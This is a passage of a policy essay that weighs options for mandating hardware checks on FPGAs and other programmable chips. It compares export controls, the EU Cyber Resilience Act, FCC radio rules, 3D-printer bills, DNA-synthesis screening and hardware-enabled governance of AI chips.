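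In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published *Silicon Lifeline*, one of the first large studies of captured equipment. It covered 27 Russian weapons and military systems and identified at least 450 different foreign components, most of them from American companies. Many weapons found in 2022 would have contained chips bought before the invasion, so the count is better evidence of Russia's dependence on foreign chips than of how well the new export controls worked.

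*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, a January 2024 report by the Kyiv School of Economics and an international group of sanctions experts, covered a larger set of about 2,800 foreign components from Russian weapons. Companies headquartered in the United States accounted for 72% of them. The report also estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods", the products most important to its weapons, in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the full-scale invasion.

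Investigators have found Xilinx and Altera FPGAs in this equipment, including missiles and drones. But the totals of 450 and 2,800 include memory, power circuits, connectors and many other parts, so neither is a count of FPGAs. Trade figures do not count them separately either, because FPGAs share customs codes with many other chips. A component's brand does not prove that its maker sold it to Russia, since chips can pass through several dealers.

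Enforcement has grown stricter. The United States and its allies agreed on a list of high-priority goods, with integrated circuits in the top tier, and asked exporters to check orders for them more carefully. In December 2023, President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's military industry. These measures made purchases slower, riskier and more expensive, but did not end the supply.

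A mandate would face a similar problem with machine controllers. A 10% drop in imports would matter to a factory that needs millions of chips, but not to someone who needs one. Export controls also apply only when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, whereas a mandated check would stay in the chip. That is the best argument for putting the rule in the hardware, if the hardware can enforce it.

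### The European Union's product-security law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for nearly all hardware and software products that connect to another device or a network. It became law in December 2024, but its main obligations apply only from 11 December 2027.

The Act lists FPGAs "with security-related functionalities" as important products in class I, the lower of two classes, alongside ASICs, microcontrollers and microprocessors with such functions. A maker can assess its own class I product if it fully applies the relevant European standards or an equivalent scheme. Otherwise an independent body must assess it. A machine does not become an important product merely because it contains such an FPGA.

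The maker must assess the security risks, ship the chip without known exploitable vulnerabilities and in a secure default configuration, and fix problems that appear later. Support must generally last at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

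These duties may lead vendors to add configuration authentication to more of their cheap chips, which would help a future mandate. But the Act requires products to protect their programs and configuration only against changes "not authorised by the user", so the user would still control the key.

The Act applies to products sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, except that the duty to report vulnerabilities applies to them either way. A company that modifies a machine in this way and sells it takes on a manufacturer's duties, but a laboratory that loads a new circuit into its own machine generally does not.

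### Locked radios and the TP-Link settlement

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American radio regulator, has long dealt with software-defined radios, in which software sets properties such as frequency and power that fixed circuits used to determine. Some of these radios use FPGAs to process the signal. The FCC normally tests a design before it goes on sale, but a later software change could make an approved radio interfere with other services.

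The FCC adopted its first rules for software-defined radios in 2001. A manufacturer that gets one certified must ensure that only approved software can be loaded and that users cannot operate the radio outside the approved frequencies and power levels. The manufacturer can choose the method, and the rules mention electronic signatures as one option. This is close to a mandated check, but the manufacturer holds any signing key, and the FCC approves the radio's behaviour rather than each software file.

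The law also allows general-purpose equipment. Ettus Research sells FPGA-based radios called USRPs as test equipment and leaves buyers responsible for using them lawfully. Universities and engineers rely on such devices, so requiring every radio to accept only approved software would considerably disrupt their work.

The main dispute was about home routers. In 2014 the FCC required makers of devices that use certain 5 GHz frequencies to secure the software that controls the radio, partly because some devices had interfered with weather radar at airports. In its 2015 guidance, the FCC asked manufacturers how they would prevent users from installing third-party software, and it named DD-WRT, a popular open-source replacement for a router's own software.

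Open-source developers objected that people use such software to repair security holes, extend the life of old routers and do research. In October 2015, about 260 technologists, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, proposed instead that manufacturers publish the code and keep it updated. The FCC responded that it had not meant to ban open-source software, and removed the reference to DD-WRT. It was concerned only with changes that took the radio outside its approved limits.

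TP-Link, a large router maker, nevertheless began to lock all the software on its routers for the American market. Blocking all replacement software was simpler than protecting the radio settings separately. The FCC was separately investigating the company because some of its routers let users select another country's settings and so exceed American power limits in the 2.4 GHz band.

A settlement in August 2016 addressed both matters. TP-Link paid $200,000 and agreed to work with open-source developers and chipmakers so that customers could install other software while keeping the radio within its legal limits. Linksys already allowed this on some of its routers by keeping the radio settings separate from the rest of the software.

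Programmable chips would create the same temptation, because their signature tests normally cover a whole configuration file. A manufacturer told to protect one safety function might therefore lock everything else too. Separating the two is harder than on a router if the safety function shares look-up tables and wires with the rest of the design. The FCC also had an advantage that a regulator of DNA synthesizers would lack, because an inspector can detect an illegal radio's signal from outside the building.

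### 3D printers that would refuse gun parts

Some American states have considered mandatory checks in 3D printers. In January 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring printers sold in the state to have technology that stops them from making guns and gun parts. Legislators in Washington State and California introduced bills with the same aim early that year. Washington's House Bill 2321 would require printers to compare each job with known gun designs and to resist attempts by technically skilled users to defeat the check.

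These bills regulate the finished product and the company that sells it. A large manufacturer could add the check to its software and block unsigned updates. But a typical home printer is made mostly of standard parts (motors, a heater, sensors and a small control board), and the control software is often open source. Many hobbyists already build printers or replace the boards for legitimate reasons, and an ordinary microcontroller would usually be enough for a replacement. Even a very strict standard for the board would therefore bind only people who kept the original one.

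The check also has to infer what an object is for from its shape, because the printer receives instructions for moving its nozzle and no description of the object's purpose. Many gun parts resemble harmless tubes, brackets and springs. A small change to a design could get it past a check for exact matches, while a looser check would block more harmless objects. Omohundro's signed list of safe sequences would avoid this problem for a DNA synthesizer, but an equivalent list of approved objects would make a 3D printer nearly useless to people who buy one to make new things.

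## How a mandate could be written, and whom it would burden

A list of approved circuits would suit most FPGA buyers as badly as a list of approved objects would suit 3D-printer owners. Legislators could instead require approval for every chip or only for the most powerful ones, require checks on buyers, regulate the finished machine, or require a second chip that supervises the first. These options differ greatly in what they would prevent and who would pay.

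### Who changes configurations, and why

Lattice's sales roughly show where small FPGAs go. In the last quarter of 2025, the company earned $92.6 million of its $145.8 million revenue, or 64%, from communications and computing, according to Futurum Group's *Lattice Semiconductor Q4 FY 2025*. Another $44.1 million, or 30%, came from industrial and automotive customers. AMD and Altera sell more large chips, so their mix is probably different.

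Telecommunications companies use FPGAs in base stations partly because standards change after installation. An operator can send a new configuration file to thousands of sites without replacing hardware. In data centres, small FPGAs control the order in which a server's parts power up, while larger ones process network traffic or run customers' own circuits. Carmakers use FPGAs to process data from cameras and radar, and may revise the circuit when they change a sensor.

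Aircraft makers change configurations less often, because a change to a safety-critical circuit requires new evidence for aviation authorities. Military users may need to change a configuration quickly, for example when an opponent's radar starts using a new signal, and would be reluctant to show the circuit to a civilian regulator. These designs are also getting harder to review. Verification Academy's *Raising the Bar in Mission-Critical Verification* describes growing complexity in aerospace and defence FPGAs, which increasingly contain their own processors.

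Chip designers probably load new configurations more often than anyone else. A company developing an ASIC usually tries the design on FPGAs first, so engineers can run real software on it before paying for masks. They may load a new version every day. Scientists also depend on frequent reconfiguration. At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, and FPGAs help select within microseconds which collisions to record. Physicists revise those circuits as their experiments change.

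Students learn digital design by loading one circuit after another onto a cheap board, and many fail at first. Retro-computing enthusiasts use FPGAs to recreate the circuits of old computers and game consoles. The owner of a MiSTer, a popular open system for this, loads a different configuration for each machine, and volunteers write and revise these configurations.

Many new configurations are repairs. Verification Academy's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) found that 87% of FPGA projects surveyed reported significant bugs reaching production. Its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that the problem has since got worse. A rule that delays new configurations would therefore also delay repairs, including those for safety and security faults.

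### Requiring approval for every chip

The broadest option is to put a regulator's permanent key in every new programmable chip, so that the chip loads only approved files. This comes closest to what Tegmark and Omohundro want, and they make a serious case for broad coverage. An adversary with an advanced AI would look for any device without a check, so every exemption is a potential weakness. For example, a strict rule for GPUs would not protect a DNA synthesizer that an exempt chip can run.

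Universal approval would stop people from loading unapproved circuits into new chips. It would not cover chips already sold, chips from countries outside the scheme, or unapproved software running on approved soft processors. Chipmakers would have to redesign their cheapest products, but most of the burden would fall on the people who need files approved.

A simple formula gives the number of reviewers:

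reviewers = designs × revisions per year × hours per review / hours worked per reviewer per year.

The only available count of designs is old and doubtful. Maxfield (2011), in *What’s the number of ASIC versus FPGA design starts?*, quotes a commonly repeated figure of 90,000 new FPGA designs in 2010, compared with 2,500 new ASIC designs, and questions where such numbers come from. Nobody appears to have published the number of revisions or how long an official review would take, so the values for these are assumptions:

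| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Released revisions per design per year | 2 | 12 |
| Hours per review | 4 | 40 |
| Total hours per year | 720,000 | 43.2 million |
| Reviewers, at 1,800 hours each per year | 400 | 24,000 |
| Cost at $100 an hour | $72 million | $4.3 billion |
| Share of the 2025 FPGA market ($11.73 billion) | 0.6% | 37% |

The low case, which assumes that software does most of the review and a person only confirms the result, would be affordable. The high case assumes a week of an engineer's time for each monthly release, and the review system would then cost more than a third of what the world spends on the chips. The number of designs may be higher than 90,000, because that figure leaves out older designs that companies still revise.

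Four hours seems too short for a review by hand. The 2026 Verification Academy study found that verification takes about half a project's time. The designers already know what the circuit is supposed to do, so an outside reviewer would need longer unless the designer supplied a proof of the required property.

Both cases include only released versions. Itoh and Kadomoto's agents made 40 FPGA builds while improving one processor. If each of the 90,000 projects made 40 builds a year and each build needed a four-hour review, the regulator would need 8,000 reviewers. The delay could matter more than the fee, because waiting one working day for each of 40 successive builds would add eight weeks to a project.

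The regulator could exempt development chips from approval, but an exempt chip can also run a machine, so the regulator would then have to control who bought development chips. These are the chips that students, researchers and small companies use most. Letting companies sign their own files would avoid the approval queue but weaken the control.

### The objections of open-hardware users

Relative to their means, mandatory review would most burden people who publish and modify circuit designs. Suppose that 100 students each build 30 circuits during a course, and each circuit needs a four-hour review. Reviewing all 3,000 would take nearly seven full-time reviewers a year. A university would be unlikely to pay for that, so students would have to use simulations or exempt boards.

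Volunteer projects would face a further difficulty because they often have no company to apply for approval or accept liability. If a volunteer publishes a new version of a retro-computing circuit, thousands of people may load it, and some will modify it first. Under universal approval, the regulator would have to treat each modified version as a new design. If it approved only the official version, the code could stay public, but people would not be allowed to load their own modified versions, which is much of the reason for publishing it.

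Open-hardware users could also object on security grounds. Today they can build a circuit with tools they have inspected, load it, and replace it if they find a fault. With a regulator's key in the chip, they would have to rely on a signing service. A government could also use the signing requirement for unrelated purposes, such as blocking circuits that perform strong encryption. These objections are much weaker against a rule for DNA synthesizers, because it would not apply to a student's development board.

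### Rules above a threshold

A threshold would spare most of these users. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues for concentrating on data-centre AI chips. It proposes a security module on each chip that blocks operation unless the firmware is up to date and, where the rules require one, the chip has a valid operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Many chips already have some of the necessary parts, and CNAS estimated that leading companies could complete the rest in 18 months to four years.

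CNAS favours a narrow scope partly because broad export controls hurt American companies and encourage other countries to build supply chains without them. A narrow rule would also need agreement among only a few allied countries. CNAS accepts that the chips would not be enough by themselves. Governments would have to track who owned them and, in some cases, inspect them for tampering.

A mandate would involve very few chips. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000 (cited in O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). O'Gara and colleagues add that only a handful of companies develop frontier models, often with more than 100,000 advanced chips each, so rules aimed at them would barely affect academic researchers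 and start-ups.

Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, also co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues that badly designed controls could threaten privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power. It recommends excluding small-scale AI computing and computing unrelated to AI from controls. A rule covering all FPGAs would conflict with both recommendations, since most FPGAs have nothing to do with AI.

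A threshold based on AI performance would stop a company from moving a large AI system to unchecked FPGA servers, if the measure reflected what FPGAs can do. The current export formula counts only arithmetic, so a better threshold would also count memory bandwidth. FPGA makers and cloud companies would pay for the check and could spread the cost over expensive boards.

A threshold based on the number of look-up tables would be a poor choice. Most of the burden would fall on companies that prototype chips, because they are the main buyers of the largest FPGAs and reconfigure them constantly, while a $10 chip that could run a synthesizer would be exempt.

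### Checking buyers and recording sales

Legislators could require sellers to verify their customers, keep records and report suspicious orders, without requiring changes to the chips themselves. This would add little to the price of large orders. If a check takes 15 minutes of staff time at $40 an hour, it costs $10, which adds one cent per chip to an order for 1,000 but doubles the price for a student buying one $10 chip.

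Records would help investigators trace the chips in a dangerous machine, and might expose a company buying large FPGA boards for an unlicensed AI cluster. But they would not show what a customer intended to load onto the chips. They would also miss second-hand chips, and a determined state could buy through dealers, as Russia has.

Buyer checks make more sense for products with few legitimate customers. A regulator could reasonably ask who is buying 100 high-memory FPGA boards or a machine that makes DNA.

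### DNA synthesizers as a test case

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a rule of this kind, NSTM-6, a national policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. It takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that also works on biological threats, explains the policy in detail in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

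Institutions that receive federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The process works as follows:

1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the screening standards and tests the organisations that screen orders.
2. A supplier verifies each customer and sends every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) to a screener that has passed NIST's tests.
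3. The screener compares the order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and reports flagged orders to the authorities.
4. The supplier keeps its records for at least eight years.

The Department of Health and Human Services will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in compliance.

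NSTM-6 comes closer than any other American rule to mandating a check on benchtop synthesizers. The machine must refuse a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, and may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified. This resembles Omohundro's suggestion that a synthesizer should make only sequences that a governing body has signed, but NSTM-6 requires the check only for federally funded purchases.

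The policy regulates the machine's behaviour, so a manufacturer could use a microcontroller, an ASIC or an FPGA. A manufacturer that chose an FPGA could lock it with its own key. The regulator would then review a small number of machine models instead of every circuit in the country. If 100 models each needed a 40-hour review every month, as in the high case above, 27 reviewers could do the work, whereas universal approval would need 24,000.

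Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise their laboratories. These penalties do not affect a private laboratory with no federal money. NTI is also concerned that a future administration could revise the policy and that NIST's duties depend on available funding.

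Biosecurity specialists told the journal *Science* that they see the policy as progress but with large gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objects that sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides escape screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. Gronvall also points out that people can modify DNA without synthesizing it from scratch, so even a perfect check on synthesizers would leave other risks.

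A bill in Congress would cover more buyers. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would apply to companies that sell synthetic DNA or synthesis equipment to anyone in the United States, including resellers. These companies would have to screen sequences, verify customers, and undergo audits and unannounced tests. An organisation that broke these rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages, and an individual up to $500,000.

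To limit the burden, the bill would also allow faster reviews for universities and other institutions with good records, and exemptions from customer checks for clearly harmless products. A law on programmable chips could use similar exemptions for teaching boards and established research groups. But the bill's screening duties apply to sellers, so someone who replaced the controller in their own synthesizer would not violate them. A mandate would need a separate offence for disabling the check, with an exception for repairs that preserve it.

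In June 2026 the leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter asking for compulsory screening, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Its publisher, the Foundation for American Innovation, is a think tank that helped to organise the letter. Suppliers that screen have a commercial reason to support such a law, because they compete with companies that save money by not screening. FPGA makers don't have the same reason, since they do not pay to inspect their customers' circuits today.

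American rules could also influence suppliers elsewhere. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt screening to keep access to the American market, even without an international treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Pressure to keep market access should work better on synthesizer makers, which have a recognisable product and need paying customers, than on people who sell loose chips.

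### Controlling the materials

Regulating what a machine consumes could reach old and modified machines as well as new ones. A synthesizer cannot work without reagents, the chemicals it uses to build DNA. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), manufacturers' duties under the American framework that NSTM-6 has replaced included tracking transfers of their machines to new users and selling proprietary reagents only to legitimate customers, even if the customer had bought the machine before the rules began.

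This approach works whatever controller the synthesizer uses, because a laboratory that replaced the FPGA would still have to identify itself to buy the next cartridge. It works best if the machine accepts only the manufacturer's own reagents, and less well if several companies sell suitable ones. The manufacturer pays for the checks, and customers may pay more for reagents because they have fewer suppliers to choose from.

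Sales limits could also help detect misuse. If a machine's approved jobs should have used two cartridges and its owner has bought ten, the supplier could ask why. Waste and failed runs would explain some differences, so a discrepancy would justify a question and perhaps an inspection, but not an automatic shutdown.

Maintenance offers a similar opportunity. An engineer from the manufacturer who comes to service a synthesizer could confirm that the original controller and its check were still in place. Controls on materials and services would be much less effective for drones or home 3D printers, because ordinary batteries and plastic are widely available and owners do their own repairs.

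### A separate chip that approves each action

A machine can have an FPGA and still enforce a rule if a fixed chip controls what the FPGA's output can do. In the motor example, the FPGA would send a request to a small ASIC, which would verify the permit and switch on the motor only if

motor = request AND approved.

With the fixed chip in place, the motor stays off whenever "approved" is 0, whatever the FPGA outputs. All 65,536 settings of the look-up table are then safe in this respect, including 0x8080, compared with only 256 without the chip. The owner could change the FPGA's configuration freely, and the regulator would not need to inspect it.

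Putting the safety check on a separate, fixed chip would spare ordinary FPGA users, since the manufacturer of the regulated machine would pay for the chip. The check would also work if someone replaced the FPGA with a microcontroller. The main weakness is that someone with the machine might physically bypass the fixed chip, so the manufacturer would need to build it into a part that is hard to replace, such as the valve assembly of a synthesizer, and seal the connections.

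The fixed chip must also be able to identify the action it is approving. One bit is enough to allow or block a motor. But a synthesizer adds nucleotides one at a time, so a single approval at the start would not prevent it from making a different sequence. The fixed chip could compare each valve command with the next letter of a signed sequence and stop the synthesis at the first difference. That is manageable for one strand at a time, but a machine that makes thousands of different strands in parallel would need a much more capable fixed chip.

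The flexHEG proposals apply a similar idea to AI chips. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a secure processor that sits between the AI chip and everything else, and can block or encrypt what passes between them. Changes to the processor's rules need signatures from a set number of authorised parties, so no single government could change them alone. The processor might require an update every three months to keep the chip running. To prevent abuse of that power, owners could always return to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on the number of connected chips.

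*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls a supervisor on the main data path an "interlock". Because an interlock can treat the AI chip as a black box, it would also suit an FPGA accelerator whose circuit may change. It would still have to identify the kind of computation from the data, which is an unsolved problem for many of the rules that governments might want.

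Petrie and Aarne estimate that integrated supervisors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unsupervised hardware in frontier AI development. This is the sum of one to four years to change the chip designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to become uncompetitive. A separate device could be added to existing servers sooner, but it would be easier to disconnect. Industrial machines last much longer than AI chips stay competitive, so 2.7 to 3.9 years would be far too short for them.

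Cost is another difference. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a cost increase of 1–2% is acceptable in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with strong high-level support. An increase of 5% is about $15,000 on the $309,000 Nvidia server in Positron's comparison, which would easily cover secure hardware, but only $1 on a $20 controller board. Legislators should therefore judge the cost against the price of the whole machine, which makes a mandate easier to justify for synthesizers than for toys and household appliances.

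### FPGAs as the enforcing part

FPGAs could also serve as the supervisor. Petrie and Aarne suggest them for some or all of the logic that checks an AI chip, for three reasons. Outside experts can audit the configuration. The silicon is a regular grid, so an inspector comparing it with the published layout may find an unauthorised change more easily than in an irregular ASIC. Developers can arrange the same logic on the grid in many different ways, which makes it hard for someone at the chip factory to plant a Trojan in the right place.

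An FPGA that supervises other hardware would need its configuration locked with a key that the machine's owner does not control. The difficulties of regulator-held keys would remain, but on a much smaller scale, because the regulator would have to approve one supervisor design for perhaps thousands of servers instead of every circuit that any FPGA owner wanted to load. To reduce the risk from a compromised supervisor, Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three from different manufacturers and following the majority.

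Small FPGAs already do a simpler version of this job in ordinary servers. Intel's Platform Firmware Resilience uses one to check the signature on a server's firmware before the main processor starts, and to restore a good copy if the check fails. Lattice sells chips for the same purpose. These products show that a programmable chip can enforce a check reliably when its configuration is locked, although the server's owner wants this protection and so has no reason to remove it.

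Petrie and Aarne consider replacing a server's plug-in management and security module with a flexHEG version. The replacement would be relatively easy to install, but most of the AI chip's data does not pass through it, so someone could more easily feed it false readings. A network card is a better place for a supervisor because data travelling between servers has to pass through it.

A law against programmable chips that lack a mandated check could hinder the hardware meant to enforce other checks. It would need to exempt approved supervisor chips or define the chips it covers by what they do in the machine.

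### Whom each rule would deter

The five designs would have very different effects on a casual user, a skilled group and a state. The ratings below are judgements, and assume that the authorities enforce each rule competently:

| Rule | Casual user | Skilled group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved signatures on every chip | Strong, once older chips become scarce | Moderate, because unchecked chips remain in circulation | Weak, because a state can make its own chips |
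| Checks above an AI threshold | Strong for AI servers, none for small controllers | Strong for large AI systems | Moderate, mainly through delay |
| Buyer checks and sales records | Moderate | Weak for one chip, moderate for many boards | Weak |
| Rules on the machine, materials and services | Strong | Moderate, stronger if the materials have few suppliers | Weak |
| Separate chip that approves actions | Strong | Moderate, depending on the seal | Weak without inspections |

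No design in the table reliably stops a state. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers could probably defeat the best current secure enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. Two governments that wanted to bind each other to a mandate would need inspections and tamper-evident seals, and would have to accept that a hidden programme could still use unchecked hardware.

Whether a mandate should be broad or narrow depends mostly on the harm it is meant to prevent. If the concern is training a dangerous AI model, CNAS has the better argument, because training needs so many powerful chips that small FPGAs add little risk. For a machine that could help someone make a pathogen, Tegmark and Omohundro are right that a rule for data centres would leave a serious gap. The machine's manufacturer can close much of that gap with a separate chip and controls on reagents, which would cost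 far less than having a regulator approve every FPGA design.

Legislators could first apply the mandate to synthesizers and large AI systems, including FPGA servers above a suitable threshold, and require manufacturers to report attempts to replace or disconnect a check. If investigators repeatedly found new FPGAs in altered synthesizers despite controls on the reagents, the case for locking the chips themselves would be stronger. Until then, a rule covering all such chips would burden thousands of known users to prevent a kind of substitution that better-designed machines might already make impractical.
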